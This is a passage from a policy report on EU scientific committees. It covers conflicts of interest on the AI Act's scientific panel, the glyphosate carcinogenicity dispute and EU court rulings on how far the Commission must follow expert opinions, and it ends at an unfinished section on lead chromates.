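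According to the European Commission, most of the 60 members work in academia, and the others in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. So the panel has no current AI company employees, as the rules require. The Commission has published all the members' biographies and declarations in one file, but its summary doesn't say how many members declared past jobs, research money or shares. Anyone who produces such a figure will have to decide what counts as a tie to industry, which EFSA and Corporate Europe Observatory disagreed about. For example, a university department's free computing credits from Google could be seen as a tie or as a normal part of doing AI research.

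Excluding members from a vote also makes an alert harder to pass, unless the panel's rules of procedure adjust for it. If ten members had to abstain from a case about one company, the other 50 would still need the usual 31 votes to send an alert. The effect is the same whether a member's tie is to the company or to its competitor.

### Should the Commission tolerate any ties?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, wrote to the Commission before it drew up the panel's rules. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent heavily on think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly. They thought this made it impossible to manage conflicts of interest on the panel, and quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency,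 who believes such conflicts must be eliminated. They also cited the D&A Pharma judgment as a warning that companies would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial.

The ICCL expected the Commission to find enough excellent academics without conflicts of interest, because the EU and its member states fund so much research. If there weren't enough, the ICCL suggested putting the experts with conflicts on the Advisory Forum, where companies have seats anyway.

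Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who criticised the national quotas, took a different view a year later. He wrote that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry, through research grants, policy work or contracts for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). He thought this need not be a problem if a decent number of members had no such ties and the panel as a whole was impartial.

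Zenner is probably right about the supply of experts. The Court of Justice had the same worry about hospital doctors, and far fewer people have tested the most advanced AI models than have treated cancer patients. But his idea of a balanced group is weaker in law than in practice. EFSA similarly told the auditors that the 21 members of a panel would keep one another in check. Yet in the Wolff case one conflicted rapporteur was enough to undo a decision, even though the CHMP has more than 30 members. If a conflicted member led the work, a balanced panel might give sound advice about OpenAI and still leave the Commission with a decision it can't defend in court.

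The ICCL's approach would protect the Commission better in court, but "eliminating" conflicts is harder than it sounds. For example, money from AI companies' investors and founders can reach researchers through foundations. In September 2026, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's ban would not cover a grant from such a donor, because the donor doesn't provide AI, but a member of the EU's panel would have to declare the grant if the donor had an interest in the panel's work.

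The Commission applies looser standards to some of its other advisers on AI. In 2026 it made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, its special envoy for industrial AI. The post is unpaid, and Snabe agreed to suspend his membership of advisory boards at Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). He kept his position at Siemens, which some members of the European Parliament accuse of trying to weaken the AI Act. The Commission denied that this was a conflict of interest and said the envoy's job was to promote innovation. Corporate Europe Observatory, Transparency International EU and two other groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment, according to The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest* (2026).

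Siemens sells AI systems, so Snabe would have had trouble qualifying for the scientific panel. Holding an envoy to a looser standard is defensible, because an envoy promotes a policy and the panel helps to enforce a law. But the Commission might find it harder to persuade a sceptical public, or a company's lawyers, that it can recognise conflicts of interest.

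## What was the glyphosate dispute about, and what did it change?

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. Monsanto, an American company that Bayer later bought, began selling it in 1974 in a product called Roundup. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, and in 2017 ECHA's RAC also declined to classify it as a carcinogen.

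Scientists argued mostly about how to interpret experiments on rats and mice. Campaigners and many politicians were angrier about EFSA's reliance on the manufacturers' own studies, which outsiders could not read. In 2019 the EU changed the law to make such studies public, though companies still commission and pay for them.

### What IARC and EFSA concluded

IARC brought 17 experts from 11 countries together for a week to review glyphosate and four other pesticides. They found "limited" evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people, "sufficient" evidence that it does so in animals and "strong" evidence that it damages DNA (IARC, 2015). The human evidence concerned non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and was "limited" because a causal link was credible but chance or a flaw in the studies could also explain the result.

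EFSA's reviewers disagreed with IARC on all three points. According to EFSA (2015), all but one of the member states' experts agreed that neither the human nor the animal studies showed that glyphosate causes cancer. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, a paper by scientists who had worked on the EU assessment, compares that assessment with IARC's.

| | IARC | EFSA and the member states |
| --- | --- | --- |
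| What they assessed | Pure glyphosate and commercial products | Pure glyphosate |
| Company studies | Only those public in enough detail | Full unpublished reports |
| Evidence in people | Limited | Too contradictory to count as limited |
| Evidence in animals | Sufficient | Isolated findings, mostly at very high doses |
| Damage to DNA | Strong evidence | Unlikely |

### Were they answering different questions?

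A popular explanation for the disagreement was that IARC assesses hazard and EFSA assesses risk. A hazard is a thing's capacity to cause harm, whatever the exposure. IARC's categories describe how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer, not how many people will get cancer from it. EFSA also has to estimate how much glyphosate people eat or breathe in. EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, called IARC's work a "first screening assessment" that should not be compared with EFSA's fuller one, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *EFSA defends conclusion to its assessment of glyphosate safety*.

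This explanation doesn't account for RAC's disagreement with IARC, because RAC too assesses only hazard, as IFT's *European Chemicals Agency concludes glyphosate is not a carcinogen* makes clear. RAC's classification also matters more than a label usually would. If RAC had presumed that glyphosate causes cancer in people, the EU's general bar on such pesticides would have left the Commission very little room to renew glyphosate's approval, however small the exposure.

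EFSA itself put more weight on the difference between glyphosate and the products that contain it. Manufacturers mix glyphosate with other chemicals, called co-formulants, that help it get into the plant. Some of these mixtures damaged DNA in experiments where pure glyphosate did not, so EFSA suspected the co-formulants. It asked national authorities to examine each product, and in 2016 the EU banned one co-formulant, POE-tallowamine, from glyphosate weedkillers.

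IARC replied that it had looked at pure glyphosate separately. Its finding of "sufficient" evidence in animals came from those experiments, and it rated the evidence of DNA damage as strong for the pure substance as well. The co-formulants may therefore explain some of the disagreement about DNA damage and about the studies of farmers, who use the mixed products, but not the disagreement about the experiments on rats and mice.

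### Published and unpublished evidence

IARC uses only evidence that anyone can obtain and check. EFSA's reviewers could read the full reports of studies that companies had submitted in confidence, so they had five valid rodent experiments that IARC had not assessed. Some of the missing results were in tables in an online supplement to *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate*, an industry-sponsored paper covering 14 rodent studies. IARC's experts set these aside because the tables lacked the detail needed for an independent assessment.

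EFSA had a good argument for reading unpublished studies as well as published ones. Journals tend to prefer striking results, so a review that excludes unpublished studies may miss many that found no effect. Regulators also require companies to follow set methods and keep records that inspectors can audit. They have reason to insist on this because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that two glyphosate studies from the early 1970s were probably falsified.

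But nobody outside the agencies could check whether EFSA had read the confidential reports correctly. The Ecologist's *EFSA and EU member states vs. WHO on glyphosate as carcinogen* complained that the companies selling the pesticides had paid for these studies and that most were closed to other scientists.

IARC's rule has drawbacks too. The Agricultural Health Study followed more than 50,000 American farmers and pesticide applicators and found no clear link between glyphosate and lymphoma. IARC thought the study's follow-up was too short for its findings to outweigh those of the other studies. Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's group, knew of newer results from the project that would have weakened the case against glyphosate, according to a Reuters investigation summarised by Genetic Literacy Project, a site that supports agricultural biotechnology. The researchers had not published those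 results, so IARC's experts could not use them. A later analysis, published in 2018, again found no link with lymphoma.

In November 2015, 96 scientists wrote to the Commission to defend IARC's conclusion. *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate* (Portier, Armstrong and colleagues, 2016), a commentary that followed, argued that the German draft behind EFSA's conclusion had "serious flaws". It defended the studies that compared people who had lymphoma with similar people who didn't. The American farm study put the risk for glyphosate users at 1.1 times that of others, but its data were compatible with anything from 0.7 to 1.9 times. EFSA replied that both sides had used the same human studies and disagreed about whether chance or other exposures could explain the links.

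### How to read a tumour count

In a typical experiment, researchers give groups of about 50 male and 50 female rats or mice different daily doses for 18 to 24 months. A control group gets none. Pathologists then count the tumours.

Suppose the doses rise in equal steps and the researchers find kidney tumours in none of the control mice, one mouse at the low dose, two at the middle dose and four at the high dose. A pairwise test could compare just the high-dose group with the control group. If glyphosate had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for significance. A trend test uses all four groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. For the same mice it gives about 2%, which is significant.

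Several glyphosate studies had this pattern. EFSA's reviewers discounted the significant trends partly because the pairwise tests were not significant. They also pointed out that the same tumours often did not appear in similar studies, and that many of the increases fell within the range seen in untreated animals in earlier experiments.

Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022), in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, concluded that the dispute was mainly about the animal evidence. The EPA had discounted trends for the same reason as EFSA, although under the EPA's own guidelines a significant result in either test is enough to reject chance as the explanation. Requiring significant results in both tests makes regulators more likely to miss a carcinogen.

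The two sides also disagreed about tumours at high doses. In a 1983 study, the males in the highest-dose group ate more than 4,800 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every day, nearly 10,000 times the daily intake EFSA considered acceptable for consumers. EFSA thought tumours at such doses might result from general poisoning. IARC replied that some had appeared in animals with no other signs of toxicity. Toxicologists use high doses because small groups can't reveal rare effects. If a chemical causes cancer in one animal in a thousand, a group of 50 will usually show no cases.

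Christopher Portier, an American statistician who advised IARC's group and later worked as a paid expert for people suing Monsanto, reanalysed 13 of the rodent studies in *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate* (2020). He ran 496 tests and got 41 significant results, covering 37 kinds of tumour in particular groups of animals. At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 25. Portier put the probability that chance explains all 41 at about one in a thousand, but chance could still account for more than half of them. When he combined the data on male mice of one strain, the trend for kidney tumours was much stronger than in most of the single studies.

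The critics were right that a significant trend deserves attention even if the pairwise test shows no significant difference, but EFSA's reviewers correctly noted that such a trend is not conclusive, especially after hundreds of tests. How much weight to give a result that appears in one experiment but not the next is partly a choice about how cautious to be, as it was with aspartame.

EU regulators are sometimes stricter than IARC. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* compared 53 pesticides that both had assessed and found that the EU's classification was stricter for 14 and more lenient for 11. Some independent experts also supported the EU on glyphosate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) Committee for Risk Assessment*, Jan Hengstler, a toxicologist in Dortmund, called RAC's 2017 conclusion scientifically justified.

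### Copied text and ghostwritten science

Germany was responsible for the first draft of the EU assessment, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the part on health. In January 2019 Stefan Weber, an Austrian specialist in plagiarism, and Helmut Burtscher, a biochemist at the environmental group Global 2000, published a comparison of BfR's report with the manufacturers' application. Members of the European Parliament had commissioned the comparison.

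Weber and Burtscher looked for passages in BfR's text that matched the application, and distinguished those BfR acknowledged copying from those it presented as its own work. In the chapters on published studies of health risks, they classed 50.1% of the text as plagiarism. BfR rejected the charge, saying that assessors normally adopt passages from an application after checking and agreeing with them, and that it had reached its own conclusions.

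That is a fair defence of copying the description of an experiment, because details such as the number of rats do not depend on who reports them. But Weber and Burtscher found that BfR had also copied the manufacturers' judgements about which published studies were reliable, and even their explanation of how they made those judgements. BfR may have agreed with all of it, but readers could not tell whether it had checked the manufacturers' reasoning or only repeated it.

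Portier inferred from his reanalysis that the regulators had also relied on the companies' statistical analyses and had not done thorough ones of their own. The laboratories that did the experiments had mostly used pairwise tests, and missed many of the trends he found. The EPA discussed only 12 of his 37 tumour findings, and he thought much the same was true of EFSA.

From 2017, lawyers for Americans who blamed Roundup for their cancer released internal Monsanto documents, known as the "Monsanto papers". In a 2015 email, a Monsanto scientist suggested that the company could write parts of a new paper for outside scientists to edit and sign. He said it had done the same in 2000 with a review of glyphosate's safety by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. Monsanto denied ghostwriting the review.

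In late 2025, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a review of glyphosate that scientists and regulators had been citing for 25 years. The journal's editor was concerned that Monsanto employees might have helped write the review without acknowledgement, and that its conclusion on cancer relied on the company's unpublished studies.

EFSA had said in 2017 that the EU's conclusion would not change even if Monsanto had ghostwritten the review. The review was one of about 700 references on glyphosate's toxicity to mammals, and the EU's reviewers had also read the original studies. This is a strong defence of the 2015 conclusion, since retracting a review doesn't alter the tumour counts in the studies it covered. It is less reassuring for people who could read the review but had no access to those studies.

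### How the studies became public

Anthony Tweedale, a campaigner and researcher, took EFSA to court for access to two studies that the EU had used to set glyphosate's acceptable daily intake. Four Green members of the European Parliament also sued for access to the unpublished cancer studies. EFSA had released data from the cancer studies but withheld the sections on methods and on the laboratories' interpretation of the results, arguing that disclosure would harm the companies' commercial interests.

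The General Court ruled against EFSA in both cases, T-716/14 and T-329/17, on 7 March 2019. Under EU law, the public interest in disclosure overrides commercial interests when information relates to emissions into the environment. The judges held that studies of glyphosate's effects are such information because farmers spray it on fields. Access has practical value, as Portier's reanalysis shows. He used full laboratory reports that a court decision had made available, though with parts blacked out.

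The EU was already changing the law. More than a million people had signed a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition to the Commission, calling for a ban on glyphosate and for regulators to stop relying on studies that pesticide companies commission. The Commission refused a ban but proposed more openness about the studies. Parliament and the Council adopted the reform as Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, which has applied since 27 March 2021.

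Companies and the laboratories that carry out their studies must now notify EFSA of each study before it begins. A company that commissions three rat studies to get a pesticide approved can't submit the two reassuring ones and leave out the third. EFSA treats an application as invalid if it includes studies the company failed to notify, or omits notified ones, without a good reason. A company that later corrects this faces a six-month delay.

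EFSA also publishes the studies when it starts to assess a valid application, and asks the public whether other relevant evidence exists. Companies can ask it to keep some details, such as a manufacturing process, confidential if they show that disclosure would seriously harm them. In exceptional cases of scientific controversy, the Commission can ask EFSA to order a verification study, which the EU pays for.

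Legislators had good reason to worry about missing studies. In 2023 the Swedish researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén examined 35 studies of pesticides' effects on the developing brain that companies had submitted to American regulators, and found that the companies had not disclosed nine of them to the EU authorities. Notification would make such omissions much easier to detect, because the laboratory reports each study separately.

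We can learn little from glyphosate about how well the reform works, because the manufacturers applied for its second renewal in 2019, before the new rules took effect. EFSA still put a great deal online, including a final assessment report that it says runs to about 11,000 pages. ECHA published summaries but not the full study reports, which it said at the time were the companies' intellectual property. Even under the new law, companies normally choose and pay the laboratories.

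### The second renewal

In 2017 the member states approved a five-year renewal for glyphosate, much shorter than the maximum of 15 years. When the manufacturers applied again, France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden wrote the first assessment together. This spread the work and made it harder to blame one national institute for the result. ECHA and EFSA held a joint public consultation on the assessment in autumn 2021.

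ECHA (2022) reported that RAC, in its opinion of 30 May 2022, had again found no basis for classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen but had kept the existing classifications for serious eye damage and toxicity to aquatic life. The Health and Environment Alliance, a campaign group, responded by accusing the EU of preparing to approve a pesticide linked to cancer. GMWatch quoted critics who counted tumours in ten of the 11 animal studies in the application. Old rats and mice often develop tumours without any pesticide, so that count proves little unless the treated animals had more tumours than the untreated ones.

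EFSA published its own conclusion in July 2023 and found no "critical areas of concern". EFSA calls a concern critical only if it affects every proposed use of a substance, so this did not mean, as many people thought, that it had found no problems. It found a high long-term risk to wild mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses. It also lacked the data to finish assessing the risk to aquatic plants, one impurity in glyphosate, and some residues in food, including those in crops such as carrots and lettuce that farmers plant after a treated crop.

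The Commission put a draft renewal to the member states' committee that autumn. Minutes from the European Commission (2023) record that on 22 September it had asked EFSA and ECHA to answer criticism from two campaign groups by 6 October. The member states voted a week after that deadline and failed to reach a qualified majority for or against, then failed again in the appeal committee in November. France and Germany, which together have about a third of the EU's population, abstained.

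The Commission then renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years, until December 2033. It banned spraying shortly before harvest to dry out a crop, and left national authorities to deal with many of the risks when they license individual products. EFSA's conclusion provided scientific support for renewal but did not determine how long the approval would last or its conditions.

### The Ramazzini study

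PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, says scientists gave EU authorities early results from a new rat study before the renewal. The Ramazzini Institute, an independent cancer research centre in Bologna, led the study and published the full cancer results in June 2025. Its researchers exposed rats to glyphosate in the womb, through their mothers' drinking water, and then in their own water for 104 weeks.

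Researchers reported leukaemia and several other cancers in rats, some at doses no higher than those the EU considers safe for people, according to Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*. This mattered because the EU's reviewers had dismissed many earlier tumours as effects of very high doses. Bayer disputed the study's methods. EHN's *Glyphosate safety faces renewed scrutiny after rat cancer study* reported that EU regulators considered the raw data essential for judging the results. BfR also called for a closer look in *Animal study on glyphosate and cancer* (2025).

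On 30 June 2025 the Commission asked ECHA and EFSA to evaluate the findings. The agencies questioned the Ramazzini researchers in Parma that December and sent further questions in February. EFSA (2026) published the questions and answers but withheld some passages at the institute's request. Independent scientists can therefore also have reasons to keep material private, and critics of company secrecy should want them to be as open as they want companies to be.

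ECHA held a public consultation in March 2026. On 8 September RAC concluded that the Ramazzini study did not change its view that glyphosate needs no cancer classification. ECHA said it would publish the full explanation within a few months. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether RAC found faults in the experiment or thought the older studies outweighed it.

On 20 November, after RAC had finished its work, the US government's National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences published three reviews of the existing evidence. *Glifosato, un istituto federale degli Stati Uniti ne conferma la cancerogenicità* (Barolini, 2026) presented them as confirmation that glyphosate can cause cancer. SEJ's *Federal Scientists Flag New Cancer Concerns With Common Herbicide* (2026) reported that they could put pressure on the EPA to change its position.

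The reviewers were more cautious, concluding that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen" but that the effects were mostly small and other studies did not always reproduce them. Health Nerd (*Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, 2026) pointed out that the two human studies the reviewers rated highest found no link with lymphoma. He also thought most of the increases in the Ramazzini rats came at the top dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram a day, which is 100 times the acceptable intake EFSA set in 2015.

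The institute is part of the department run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has argued for years that glyphosate is dangerous. There is no evidence that he changed the reviews, but scientists who work for him may face pressure to find harm, just as the Commission's old food committees faced pressure to overlook it.

### What happens when an assessment is late

Glyphosate's approval was due to expire in December 2022, but EFSA had not finished its work, so the Commission extended the approval by a year. It was the fourth extension. EU law allows extensions if the applicant is not to blame for the delay. The Aurelia Stiftung, a German foundation that protects bees, asked the Commission to review the decision and went to court when it refused. Bayer supported the Commission in the case, *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (General Court of the EU, 2025).

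Aurelia won on 19 November 2025, along with two groups that had challenged extensions for other pesticides. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Plant protection products* (2025), the judges held that extensions are exceptional and that the Commission may not grant them automatically. The Commission must decide how much longer each assessment needs and check whether the applicant contributed to the delay, for example by supplying poor data, even if the authorities were also slow.

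Without that check, a company could benefit from submitting weak evidence, because regulators would ask for more and the company would keep selling the product during the longer assessment. GGSC (2025), the law firm that represented Aurelia, said routine extensions had kept hundreds of pesticides on sale while regulators were still assessing them.

The judgment annulled the Commission's refusal to review the extension, not the extension itself. In May 2026 Aurelia formally asked the Commission to carry out the review. In July the Commission answered that the ten-year renewal had made the review unnecessary. Aurelia sued again on 16 September, this time for failure to act. Aurelia Stiftung's *Glyphosat* (2026) argues that a later approval can't make the earlier one lawful. The Commission has a practical point, because a review can't undo a year of spraying that ended in 2023. But if a new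 approval always excuses an unlawful extension, the Commission has less reason to follow the judgment next time.

Other cases challenge the ten-year renewal. Three French groups, including Agir pour l'Environnement, argued their case before the General Court for six hours in April 2026, and Bayer again appeared on the Commission's side. On 30 October, the groups were still waiting for a ruling, according to Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate* (2026). Aurelia and PAN Europe have brought separate cases.

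Legislators may reduce the problem of late assessments by requiring fewer of them. Moreau (2026) reported in *«La parole des scientifiques est bafouée»* that the member states agreed on 30 September 2026 on a reform that would extend many pesticide approvals by several years. Environmental groups see this as a further weakening of health protection. The reform would save regulators work, but it might also delay full assessments of new evidence. RTL's *Simplification" ou "imprudence" sanitaire* (2026) reported in November that the vote on the reform had been postponed to early 2027.

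### Judging an AI model from its maker's tests

The AI Office will often be in the position EFSA was in with glyphosate. AI companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, decide what the results mean and send their account to the AI Office. The companies know their models best, and the public would otherwise have to pay for all the testing. But there is a risk that the AI Office and the panel will check a company's reasoning without doing any of their own.

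Suppose a company reports that its new model gives novices no significant help in growing a virus. The panel would need the result for each participant, because a different statistical test might lead to a different conclusion, as happened with the mice. The panel would also need to know how many trials the company had run. If the company ran five and reported only the most reassuring one, even a perfect analysis of that trial would mislead the panel.

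A notification rule like EFSA's could help with this. The Commission could ask companies to register the main trials they intend to use as evidence of safety, before the trials start, and later to report all the results. Applying the rule to every test would be impractical, because AI developers run tests all day while they build a model.

Publishing the evidence is harder for AI than for a glyphosate rat study, because a full record of a model helping with a virus might teach someone to make a weapon. The AI Office could show such records to panel members with the right expertise and publish only the method and the totals. At present only three panel members may see a company's confidential documents, so very few people could catch a mistake.

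AI models should be easier to test independently than glyphosate was. The Ramazzini researchers had to follow rats for two years, but evaluators can repeat many AI tests within days if they have access to the same version of the model with the same safeguards. Article 92 allows the Commission to demand that access. The Commission could have independent evaluators repeat the few tests that matter most to a company's case for safety and compare the results with the company's own.

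## When must the Commission follow a committee's opinion?

The Commission almost never has to follow a scientific committee's opinion. EFSA's conclusion on glyphosate, for instance, did not bind it. But the law can require the Commission to ask for an opinion before deciding, take the opinion into account, and explain any departure from it. In 2002 an EU court set a high standard for that explanation. The Commission has since lost several cases in which it broadly agreed with its scientists, because it must check whether the evidence supports its decision even when the opinion is favourable.

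### The duties in food, medicines and chemicals

| Decision | Must the Commission ask for an opinion? | Must it take the opinion into account? | Must it explain a departure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food safety measure | Depends on the product | Yes, under Article 6 of the General Food Law | Not under Article 6, but some product laws require it, such as the one on genetically modified food |
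| Authorising a medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes, in detail, under Article 10 of the 2004 medicines regulation |
| Restricting a chemical | Yes | Yes | Yes, in detail, under Article 73 of REACH |
| Authorising a use of a very dangerous chemical | Yes, under Article 64 of REACH | Yes, under Article 60 of REACH | No special duty |
| Acting on a general-purpose AI model | No | The AI Office must evaluate any alert it receives | No special duty |

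Until its successor applies in December 2028, the European Parliament and Council's 2004 regulation covers medicines that the Commission authorises for the whole EU. REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, has a stricter procedure besides restrictions for "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer. After a set date, nobody may use such a substance unless the Commission has authorised that use. RAC and SEAC each give an opinion on a company's application for authorisation.

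A duty to take an opinion into account is weak by itself, since an official can consider the opinion and then do something else. A duty to explain the decision in writing is stronger, because a court can check the explanation. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires every EU legal act to state its reasons, so the Commission must give reasons even where no special duty applies. The treaty doesn't specify how good those reasons must be when they contradict a committee of scientists, so the courts worked that out in a case about animal feed.

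### Pfizer and the antibiotics in animal feed

For years farmers added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed because the animals grew faster and ate less. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one such antibiotic, virginiamycin. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and related drugs, and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people.

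Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed after its veterinary laboratory warned of this danger. The laboratory acknowledged there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors were not yet using the related drugs. The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), whose work EFSA later took over, whether the ban was justified. In July 1998 SCAN said it was not. It saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and said nobody could assess the risk fully without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. A week later Denmark submitted an experiment on live rats, but SCAN replied that it added nothing new.

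In December the Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed throughout the EU, on a proposal from the Commission. Pfizer went to court, arguing that the institutions had pursued "zero risk" for political reasons and had ignored their own experts.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, decided on 11 September 2002, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) agreed with Pfizer that the EU institutions may not aim for zero risk or ban a product on conjecture. But it held that the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN) only advised the institutions. SCAN's members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate, so they could not decide how much risk society should accept.

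*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) reports that the court lets institutions disregard an opinion only if they give specific reasons for their own findings and compare those findings with the committee's. The scientific level of those reasons must be "at least commensurate" with that of the opinion.

The institutions met this standard partly because they relied mainly on points that SCAN had analysed. They added three studies of the link between feed and resistance in people. International bodies, including the World Health Organization, had already recommended ending the practice. SCAN wanted better figures before anyone drew a conclusion, but the institutions thought the existing evidence was enough to act on. The court held that they did not have to wait.

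The rest of the disagreement was about how cautious to be. Pfizer said that doctors could switch to newer antibiotics and that the resistant bacteria infected only people with weak immune systems. The court answered that resistance is practically irreversible, that doctors need several antibiotics to choose from, and that protecting very vulnerable patients is a legitimate aim.

The rat experiment was the weakest part of the institutions' case. The court held that SCAN's brief reply was not a scientific opinion, because the committee had not followed its own procedure or given reasons. The institutions argued that a committee of national officials had examined the experiment instead, but the court rejected this because those officials were not independent and did not publish their analysis. The court still excused the institutions, because they already knew enough about the subject to assess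 the experiment properly.

In a parallel case about another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, the institutions had not asked SCAN for an opinion. The Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) allows this only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. The court found the research on similar antibiotics sufficient.

So the standard was easier to meet than it sounds, at least for the institutions that first had to meet it. An institution that departs from an opinion to protect health, and can cite respectable studies, has a good chance of winning in court. *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (Times Higher Education, 2002), which reprints the court's press release, notes that the institutions' different view had to rest on the protection of health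 alone. The Commission might therefore find it harder to defend overriding a committee's warning to help an industry, and it could not easily use *Pfizer* as a precedent.

### Reasons as a commitment

Paskalev (2012) argues in *Taking Reasoning Seriously* that the court in *Pfizer* checked whether the institutions' conclusions followed from their premises, not whether each premise was true. Judges are not toxicologists and may seem unqualified to compare the scientific level of two arguments, but they can make this more modest check. It still stops an institution from choosing a result first and then looking for a study to support it.

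Paskalev also argues that the reasons an authority gives restrict what it can do later. EFSA had supported approving a genetically modified potato on the grounds that it was very unlikely to pass on resistance to certain antibiotics, and that those antibiotics were unimportant in medicine anyway. Then the World Health Organization listed them as very important. EFSA kept its conclusion, saying that either ground alone was enough, and lost a good deal of credibility. Five member states challenged the approval in court. They won in 2013, but on a procedural point, because the Commission had not resubmitted its revised drafts to the member states' committees.

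If EFSA had given no grounds for its opinion, the new report would have embarrassed nobody.

### How far judges review the science

Two months after *Pfizer*, the same court ruled on a group of slimming drugs in *Artegodan v Commission*. The drugs suppressed appetite and carried serious risks if people took them for long. In 1996 EMA's committee for human medicines, the predecessor of the CHMP, concluded that they were still worth using for up to three months. The committee accepted an average weight loss of 2 to 5 kilograms as evidence that the drugs worked, and the Commission agreed.

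By 1999 the committee had changed its mind. New medical guidelines classed obesity as a chronic condition, so a drug had to keep weight down for at least a year. These drugs had never been shown to do that, and patients regained weight soon after stopping. In March 2000 the Commission relied on the committee's conclusions and ordered the member states to withdraw them.

The Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawal for two reasons. The Commission had no power to withdraw these drugs, because national governments had authorised them. Even if it had had the power, the withdrawal would have been unlawful, because the committee had reached opposite conclusions from identical data. Doctors' views on what counts as success had changed, but the court held that a new consensus without new data was not enough to withdraw an authorised medicine. The court was concerned for companies that had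 already proved their case and had a valid authorisation. That requirement seems a little hard on the committee, because doctors sometimes raise their standards without a new trial.

Lawyers still cite the judgment mainly for what it tells judges to leave alone. In the full text, which the legal database BAILII republishes, the court held that it could not substitute its own assessment for the committee's. It could check only three things:

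- whether the committee had functioned properly
- whether its opinion was internally consistent
- whether the opinion gave reasons, with a "comprehensible link" between the evidence and the conclusion

If a company submitted expert reports that reached the opposite conclusion, the committee also had to explain any significant disagreement with them. This duty was especially strict where the science was uncertain.

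The court added that an unlawful committee opinion made the Commission's decision unlawful too, because the Commission could not assess medicines itself and the opinion was therefore essential to its decision. This is why a badly chosen expert could invalidate the refusal of Hopveus in *D&A Pharma*. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2003) decided the *Artegodan* appeal solely on the Commission's lack of power, so it did not rule on this part of the reasoning. Later cases have still applied the same idea to chemicals.

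### Titanium dioxide: the committee's mistake

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paint, medicines and toys. In 2016 the French health and safety agency ANSES proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. In 2017 RAC chose the weaker category of "suspected" carcinogen. The Commission followed RAC in 2019 and applied the classification to powders containing at least 1% particles no wider than 10 micrometres. Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued.

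RAC had relied heavily on the Heinrich study, in which rats that inhaled the powder developed lung tumours. The companies argued that the rats might have developed tumours because so much dust had overloaded their lungs, which almost any dust could do. To judge this, RAC had to estimate the dust's volume, which depends on its density. Tiny particles of titanium dioxide clump together with gaps between them, so a clump is less dense than a single particle. If the clumps are half as dense, for example, the same weight of dust fills twice the volume, and a calculation based on single particles underestimates the overload.

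The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the judges found a manifest (clear and serious) error in the assessment of the study's reliability. They also held that the classification could apply only to substances with an intrinsic property of causing cancer. The Commission had made the same error as RAC because it relied on RAC's opinion, according to a note on the website of Chambers, a guide to law firms.

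France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 the Court of Justice's Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent recommendation, advised them to restore the classification, Mondaq reported. The judges upheld the annulment instead. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), the General Court had gone too far when it decided for itself that RAC's density figure was inappropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. But it was entitled to find that RAC had not considered all the relevant factors. The judges did not need to examine the dispute over intrinsic properties.

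The two findings differ little in practice, because a judge can't say that RAC left out a relevant factor without understanding why clumping matters to a calculation about rats' lungs. Bailleux, a legal scholar, sees the distinction as a sign that the Court of Justice was reluctant to carry out a real review for manifest error. The Commission still lost, because its officials had failed to notice an omission that a committee of specialists had also missed.

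### Lead chromates: the Commission's own homework

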